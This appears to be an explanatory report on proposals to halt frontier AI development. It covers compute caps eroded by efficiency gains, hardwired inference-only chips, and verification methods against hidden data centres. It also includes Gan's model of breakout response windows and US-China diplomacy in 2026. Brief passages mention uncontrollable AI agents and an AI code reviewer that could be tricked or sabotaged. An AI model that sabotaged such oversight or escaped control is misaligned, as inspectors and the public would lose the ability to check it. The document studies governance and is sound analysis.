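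A limit on compute becomes looser as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability, then after one year a run at the limit can match one that would have needed three times as much compute when the limit was set. After two years the factor is nine, and after three years it is 27.

Estimates of *g* vary enormously. Barnett cites figures from 3 to 60. The last column of this table uses the rough figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra:

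| Efficiency gain per year | Value of a capped run after one year | After three years | Time until a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 27 times | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 6 times | 216 times | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 60 times | 216,000 times | 1.7 years |

So the same limit might hold back models like Astra for more than six years or for less than two. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at the slowest rate. Regulators would have time to react to a steady threefold gain, but they might not have time to react to another invention of that size. A different approach to AI that needed very little compute would make the limit useless.

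These rates also come from a period when developers' compute grew every year, and nobody has measured what happens when a law stops that growth. Efficiency might improve faster, since it would be the main legal way left to build a better model. But researchers usually need large runs to confirm that a new method works at scale, and the treaty would forbid those. Companies would also have less reason to pay for the research if they couldn't use it to sell a more capable model.

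Copying would become less useful as well. Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Following helps partly because American companies have already shown which efficiency improvements work. If the leaders stopped, their followers would have to find out for themselves. A cap would probably slow efficiency gains considerably but not end them.

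Regulators could respond by lowering the limits, but that would work only for a short time. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. Soon after, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. A halt that lasts more than a few years therefore needs limits on research too.

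### Restricting research

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also cover distributed training, new ways to manufacture AI chips and the design of more efficient chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

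Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A government that recruited many of them for a secret project would have trouble hiding it. The wider AI community is much larger, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

American law already has a similar rule for nuclear weapons. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about them as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

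AI research would be harder to contain. Much of the knowledge is already public, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. Others could move to a country outside the treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could develop better algorithms on a small secret cluster and then use them for training on its large, monitored one. The list of approved techniques is meant to prevent this by letting inspectors reject a run that uses an unfamiliar method. But the list would not help if the training also took place on secret chips.

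Deciding which research is dangerous would also be hard. A better training procedure for a medical model may work just as well for a general one. The technical body could stop a great deal of useful science by interpreting the rules too broadly, or let researchers continue much of the prohibited work under another name by interpreting them too narrowly. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and defend it only because limits on compute would fail without it.

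AI systems that can do the research themselves would weaken these controls further, since interviews and employment records can't detect research done by software. Data centres could screen what people ask their models to do. But inference needs so few chips that this screening would give high confidence only if nearly every cluster in the world used it.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen, published a plan for a "hardwired pause", which relies less on monitoring how people use their chips. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Meanwhile, governments would register the existing training chips and check that their owners used them only for inference. Owners would phase out the old chips once the new ones were available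 in large numbers. Holliday suggests a pause of about ten years.

The plan is possible because training keeps rewriting a model's weights, while inference only reads them. A designer can therefore restrict the operations needed for training and still make a fast chip for inference. Holliday claims that training on such a chip would be too inefficient to be practical, not that it would be impossible.

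The most extreme chip design has the weights of one model built permanently into its circuits. The Toronto company Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which contains a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test when AI Central's *Hardwired* described it. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips of that size.

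Few customers want a chip that is tied to one model when a better model may appear within months. A pause would remove this drawback, so the plan could create demand for such chips. Companies could also keep earning money from inference, which makes the plan easier to accept than one that switches off data centres.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday believe the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their argument relies on the supply chain being concentrated and frontier training being large in scale. To go well beyond Astra, anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade everyone else that those chips were running inference. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

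The condition about efficiency is hard to meet. If efficiency tripled every year, two chips could do work after ten years that now takes 100,000. Efficiency could improve by a factor of no more than about 1.6 a year if that work is still to need at least 1,000 chips after ten years. That is roughly half the lowest rate that Barnett cites. A model well beyond Astra would need more chips, so efficiency could improve somewhat faster. Even so, a ten-year pause seems plausible only if the pause itself slows research a great deal or if governments remove almost all the chips that can train models.

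The phase-out is therefore essential, and it would also reduce the compute overhang that a ban on training alone would build up. Developers would have few training chips left when the pause ended and would first have to rebuild their supply, though they would still benefit from any algorithms discovered during the pause.

The existing stock of chips is the plan's biggest weakness. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the pause might not last without a complete enough count of them. Fithian expects most owners to have declared their chips already, since a company that hid $10 million of computer equipment from the tax authorities would lose large tax deductions. That is a good reason to expect declarations from ordinary businesses, but not from smugglers or armed forces. He also admits that the tools for checking whether a chip is training a model need more development, so the plan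 would be most vulnerable in its early years.

A hardwired model's behaviour can also be changed. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter how a model behaves without changing its main weights. Someone could train an adapter on a few ordinary chips and load it onto thousands of hardwired ones. Manufacturers could leave this memory out, but then nobody could use an adapter to correct a dangerous fault in the model. Even if the weights never changed, users could get better results by giving the model more time to reason.

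A halt would also restrict scientists, who train their own specialised models on the same kind of chip. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose "scientific preserves", internationally governed facilities where researchers could use training chips for openly declared work. Larger preserves would save more research, but they would also be more tempting places to restart frontier training. Finally, companies with approved models could face no new competition for ten years, so governments would have to regulate their prices.

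### Models that nobody can take back

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The weights of the largest such models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Copies run without any connection to the developer, so the developer can't switch them off, and users can remove the safety training. A government could order websites to delete the files, but it couldn't find every copy that people had already saved.

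A model that its developer keeps private is not much easier to eliminate. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and engineers save intermediate versions. A company that deleted every copy could not prove it to a foreign government. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, so in practice a halt can't undo the creation of a dangerous model.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft treaty would allow, and had released many of them openly. The treaty would let people keep using these models. A ban on using them would be very hard to enforce, because nobody would have to register a cluster of 16 H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one of the largest open models.

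A halt could still prevent the release of anything more capable and make it difficult to improve the old models much. It could also limit how many copies people run at once. One copy of a model runs on a few chips, but thousands running together need a large data centre, where inspectors could insist on approved models. This would do little against a criminal who needs only one copy, but more against a project that used huge numbers of AI agents for research.

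The longer governments wait to impose a halt, the more capable the models that remain in circulation afterward will be. Chinese open-weight models are catching up with the best American models and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The treaty's permission to keep using existing models also depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that those models could do little to help create superintelligence. That judgement is less certain now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for self-improvement. If governments agreed to a halt today, they would have to decide whether to let such models keep running unsupervised.

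AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple stopgap that would require AI companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. The companies could then not train new models or use their own models for research, but customers could still ask a model to help with AI research.

### Entering a halt in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept the whole treaty at once. They outline a gradual route, as one possible scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. Negotiations on binding limits and trials of ways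 to verify them would follow before the treaty took effect. Governments would use the halt to work on alignment, unemployment and concentrated power, and would allow superintelligence once they had solutions.

Governments could also register sites in stages, declaring those with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This order deals with the most powerful clusters first, but gives the owners of smaller ones time to hide them.

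Arms control has usually developed step by step, so a gradual approach is realistic. But the early stages would not stop anyone from training larger models, publishing better algorithms or releasing weights. Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections today can accept them later.

Barnett therefore wants governments to take more modest steps now, whether or not they ever decide on a halt. They could require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He considers the drawbacks small compared with the value of keeping a halt possible. Opponents of a halt may see these steps as the beginning of one, and chip buyers would lose some privacy and independence even if no halt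 followed. Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so there may be no warning before it is too late.

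## How rivals could check each other, and how long an agreement could last

Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word that it had stopped training frontier models. Each would want to know where the other's chips were, how they were being used and whether anyone was working in secret. Each would also need to detect a violation early enough to respond, which may become harder the longer a pause lasts, even if both countries comply.

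### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Inspectors could count chips without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. The main obstacle is political, because the visits would also show a rival how large each site is and some of how its owner protects it.

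Chips could instead report their location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The owner would reveal only a general location, and no foreigner would have to enter the building. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and the reports would be worthless if anyone extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

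Outsiders can already find many large data centres without the owners' help. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch maps them from satellite images, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. Epoch estimated that a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, used 691 megawatts of power and had cost $18 billion to build so far. Analysts would have less evidence in a country that doesn't publish permits.

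### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. To find out, they could have the owner record everything its chips do, then repeat a sample of the work elsewhere and compare the results. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a large training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 99% of those, the remaining 72,000 are equivalent to 100 chips running for the same 30 days.

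Repeating the work would expose code and model weights, so both governments would need a facility that they trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford proposal that is still at the design stage, would reduce how much the owner has to hand over. Devices on every cable into a data centre would convert the data passing through into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. An auditor could later select some of the traffic, and the owner would have to send the original data to a secure facility to show that they matched the hash.

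Other checks reveal less about an owner's work but are easier to fool. Power use gives some indication of what chips are doing, but an owner with a government's resources could probably disguise it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text of a model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think one version that can be added to existing chips could be ready in under two years.

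*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) predicts that the rules governments negotiate will depend largely on which ones can be verified. It also suggests that checking only totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of compute used for training, would probably not be enough.

### Looking for secret projects

All these checks work only at sites inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines 28 ways to enforce limits on research and concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. It cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But a secret project would eventually need more chips to test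 its ideas at scale, and those would be easier to detect.

Intelligence work and whistleblowing, both old methods, are the most useful ones against secret projects. Intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring or chip rentals and talk to people close to a project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer whistleblowers similar rewards and asylum for their families.

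Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the treaty banning chemical weapons allows at chemical sites. The researcher's own government might observe the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a secret state project in front of an official. The treaty also lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

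Inspectors could work full time at known AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could review each company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the system received all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it.

| Method | What it can do | Readiness | What it exposes |
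|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspections | Detect missing or undeclared chips at known sites | Ready, if governments allow access | Size, layout and security of sites |
| Chips that report their location | Detect chips that have moved | Needs chips that resist tampering | General location |
| Repeating declared work | Detect false records | Needs a facility both sides trust | Code and weights, inside that facility |
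| Hashes of network traffic | Detect undeclared work when its results leave the site | Design only | Selected data, inside a secure facility |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Prevent large training runs | Needs minor changes to existing technology | The site, but no code |
| Intelligence gathering | Find hidden sites and projects | In use | Whatever the agencies learn |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Reveal secret research and hidden sites | Ready | Anything the witness knows |
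| Automated code review | Detect prohibited research at known companies | Needs development | Ideally, only violations |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that no single method is foolproof, but several can cover each other's weaknesses. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 66%. The real figure would be lower if whatever hid a project from one method also hid it from the others.

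Most of the technical methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for them, so governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could start with more intrusive inspections. But a government could abuse intrusive methods by using the monitoring of AI researchers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

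### How much detection is enough

Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) borrows an idea from cryptography about cheaters who want to stay hidden. They are deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the gain from cheating.

A government has little to fear from being caught violating an agreement if its rival learns of the violation too late to respond. The rival needs a long enough response window, the time it has to act on a breakout before it becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how this window changes during a pause and what it would take to deter a breakout.

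### A leader, a follower and a pause

Gan's model follows two countries through a "takeoff period". It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

Here *t* is time in months and *K* is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months. The leader spends a share *x* of it on capability research. Gan sets ε to 0.5, so four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast. φ(*F*) is how much AI of capability *F* helps with the research, and it increases tenfold over the period. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only about the last three.

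The danger of a catastrophe in any month is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × *e*^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of using AI of capability *F*. The term with *k*(*F*) is the danger of moving to a more capable, untried system, and it falls to zero during a pause. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later stage by *e*^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

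The follower's capability, *B*, rises at the rate

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ × (*F* − *B*)

The first part is the follower's own research, whose basic speed *a* doubles every year as its compute grows. Dividing φ(*B*) by φ(0) measures how much the follower's AI helps compared with AI at the start of the takeoff. The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader. Each month it closes a share δ of the gap this way, about 10.6% in Gan's example. (Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes.)

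If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. When *a* is constant and the follower's AI doesn't speed up its research, the time to catch up is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead. At *u* = 3.9 this factor is 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

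The example gives 12 months because Gan chose *a* and δ to match a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from estimates by the AI Futures Project. In the full version of the example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured that share directly.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their compute continues to grow. A follower that breaks out later therefore starts with a higher *a* and catches up sooner. The time it needs falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two. If the agreement gives inspectors a year to find any violation, that deadline looks adequate on the first day. But if a follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors found the violation ten months later, they would have met the deadline, and the follower could already have overtaken the leader.

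In this model, a mutual pause greatly reduces the danger if the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to make the other's safe. On that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36 months. If the other country's takeoff instead stays dangerous until it too is complete, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

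### The price of deterrence

Gan next asks whether both countries would agree to a pause and keep to it. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. If one advances while the other waits, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both advance.

Monitoring can change this if a country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own programme, leaving the cheat with a payoff of only 1.0, as in a race. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, a breakout is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 on average, or about 2.5. That is no better than complying, so a 32% chance is enough to deter it. If the response window halves, inspectors must find violations at twice the rate to keep that chance at 32%, so deterrence gets harder as the window shrinks.

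The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5. In Gan's example, the cost rises above this limit before the end of the second year:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
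| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at a response window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that month, but both countries would rather race than pay them. They might also race from the start if each expected the other to cheat.

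A 32% chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that tried a breakout anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of discovering a breakout in time. A government that suspects its rival is reckless or misjudging the odds may find a 49% chance much too low.

### What the dates depend on

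The date changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
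| The leader would gain 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes compliance safer and therefore more valuable, while a breakout remains just as dangerous. Both countries will then pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the pause, so Gan's calculation no longer applies.

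A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, because it relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such rivals becomes possible if monitoring costs half as much, so cheap verification matters most when rivals are closely matched.

Gan counts the money and other resources that monitoring takes, but not the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. If including this harm doubled the cost of monitoring in Gan's example, there would be no agreement. Techniques that hide code and weights from inspectors can therefore make an agreement last longer, as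 well as protect companies' secrets.

The payoffs are the weakest part of the calculation. They depend on how much each country values survival and strategic control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. They are also based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, while the rest of the model uses 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from a race is 28%, a pause is worth so little that the agreement holds only through month 0.1.

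Overtaking a paused leader also might not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader's frozen capability within a year. But if the leader waits the full 36 months, it restarts with far more compute and still completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout is decisive only if it can do something irreversible during its temporary lead. Governments that doubt a follower could do so could tolerate a much shorter response window.

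The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The more reliable result is that the response window shrinks whenever the follower's research capacity grows, even though the visible gap stays the same.

### If chip production stops too

The window shrinks only because compute keeps growing during the pause. If governments also stopped chip production, a follower that broke out in the third year would start with no more compute than one that broke out on the first day. By Gan's equation, the follower would then need about 15 months to catch up, whenever it broke out during the pause. That is much longer than the critical window, so the cost of monitoring would stay within what the countries are willing to pay.

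But better algorithms could shorten the catch-up time. If training efficiency tripled every year, the slowest recent estimate, and each gain worked like extra compute, the catch-up time would fall to about 7.1 months by month 24, barely above the critical window. A freeze on chips alone would extend the agreement from 18.9 months to about two years. Freezing both chips and research could extend it much further. Gan's model includes no estimate of the cost of either freeze.

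A freeze would also make inspectors' work easier, since they would have a fixed number of chips to track. But any hidden chips would matter more as the declared stock wore out.

### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a much longer plan, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and named the strategy Plan A. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

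In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explains how the two countries would verify the deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and use customer records to trace existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips would then go to secure data centres that both countries could audit. The group thinks the monitoring technology for this would take one or two years to prepare.

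A reader's *Executive summary* adds that all new training would stop temporarily while the countries negotiated. It would resume under total research transparency, a rule requiring frontier companies to publish their algorithms. The purpose is for the countries to "let each other see all the AI research", a phrase that *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) quotes from the plan. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on capability together until they paused in 2035. Eventually either government could stop the chips in the audited data centres at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

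Plan A would make a breakout harder in ways that Gan's main example leaves out. A country that could switch off its rival's declared chips could respond without first spending months restarting its own programme, although each country would have to trust the other not to use the switch as a threat. Complete openness about research would make undeclared work easier to recognise, but it would also bring the two countries closer in capability, and Gan finds that equally capable countries have less time to respond.

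Gan's dates don't apply directly to the 2035 pause, because his takeoff period ends at about the level of capability where that pause begins. But they still raise a problem for it, because Plan A projects that compute will grow enormously in the 2030s. A country that seized control of its declared data centres during the pause would therefore have far more compute than at the start of the deal. If the off switch failed, the response window could be very short.

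Hidden chips would not have the switch. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations suggest this is plausible if the hidden stock can't grow. Suppose a country with as much compute as the leader hid 1.5% of it at the start of the takeoff, spent the usual half of that on capability research and learned nothing from others. Its secret project would need about 21 years to complete the takeoff, or only four if the hidden compute doubled every six months. Controlling new chips therefore matters more to Plan A than finding the last old ones. Published algorithms would shorten both times, because the secret project could use them.

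The AI Futures Project doesn't want the pause to last much longer than necessary, and *Introducing Plan A* gives three main reasons. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project can make more progress the longer the pause lasts. Finally, better chips and algorithms will eventually let small, scattered computers train dangerous AI, after which no government could verify compliance. During the pause, AI systems at the level of top human experts would work on alignment inside secure data centres. If they failed to solve it before the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with far more capable systems.

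### When a pause should end, and who decides

An agreement needs rules for ending as well as for checking compliance. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) looked at major weapons and environmental treaties and found that none specified what would have to be achieved before its limits ended. Most had rules for withdrawal, often allowing a member to leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

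Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by how well they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments and how often earlier treaties have used them. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is clear and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives. A period without serious AI incidents would be fairly easy to confirm, but it would be weak evidence about more capable systems, and someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an incident.

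Progress in safety is the best guide to the danger, but nobody agrees on how to measure that progress. Governments could leave the decision to a council of experts, though they might reject the agreement rather than let outsiders overrule them. They could also require a model to pass a specific test, such as resisting every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that held up fairly well during 3,000 hours of testing by specialists. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated all its safeguards within five days.

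Finke would let governments start the limits before they know how to end them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member governments would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

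This gives the final decision to governments, which makes them more likely to sign. It also favors the country that most wants to resume development. An extension needs agreement, so that country can reject every proposed condition and wait for the term to run out. An open-ended halt favors the country that most wants it to continue. Which arrangement is better depends on whether resuming too early would be worse than waiting too long.

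Finke would also let a country leave after an extraordinary event if it gave four months' notice. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. The quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. He would drop the clause if no outsider were capable of this, since members could misuse it to escape their obligations.

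The four-month notice period is shorter than Gan's critical window of 6.89 months, but the two aren't directly comparable, because notice warns rivals at once and the window applies to a country that cheats without warning. The greater danger is a country that starts its breakout in secret and gives notice only when it is nearly ready.

Finke's five-year term is also much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If chip production continued and monitoring stayed expensive, the agreement could stop being worth keeping before the new organisation finished its work. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection each year or schedule an earlier restart. An earlier restart would keep the response window from shrinking too far but leave less time for the safety research that makes a pause worthwhile.

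## Whether governments would agree and enforce

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit how capable it becomes.

In September, as Amodei and others were calling for a slower pace, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Before President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). As the visit ended, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

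CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump argued against a pause by citing the American lead, which he put at a year or more, while noting that some people say two. Amodei's estimate is shorter, at six to 12 months. If Trump is right, the United States could pause for longer than Amodei thinks and still be ahead, so a long lead is a poor argument against pausing. Trump's conclusion follows only if the danger is small or if keeping the whole lead matters more than reducing the danger.

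The evidence that China rejects a slowdown is weaker. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders rebuffed the calls from the American technology industry. But the most explicit account of China's position comes from Trump. Xi himself said publicly only that AI should always develop "under human control", which doesn't commit him to any particular speed. He does have reasons to refuse a halt. A freeze at today's level would leave China behind, much as the Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union without the bomb. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that China is also courting other countries with open-source AI. A halt would force it to stop releasing better models.

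### The White House accord

On 29 September, three days after refusing to slow AI development, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law enforces it.

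At a meeting with the government in early December, the companies said they would form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and that they wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committee will judge whether companies are keeping to the accord. None of the commitments sets a level of capability at which a company must stop, so a company could keep all of them and train models as fast as before. The auditors might still be useful to a later government that wanted a binding limit, because they would already know how the laboratories work.

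The administration's main coordinating body has a different purpose. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Its task is to keep the United States ahead. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including systems far below superintelligence as researchers use the word.)

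### From Washington to Shenzhen

At the September summit, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start working. InfoCom points out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that it also did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" but also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

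On 10 November, Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that the talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. Those dangers most worry supporters of a halt, but a protocol for responding to an uncontrollable agent would not prevent anyone from building one.

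Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work, and the word "major" is open to wide interpretation. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

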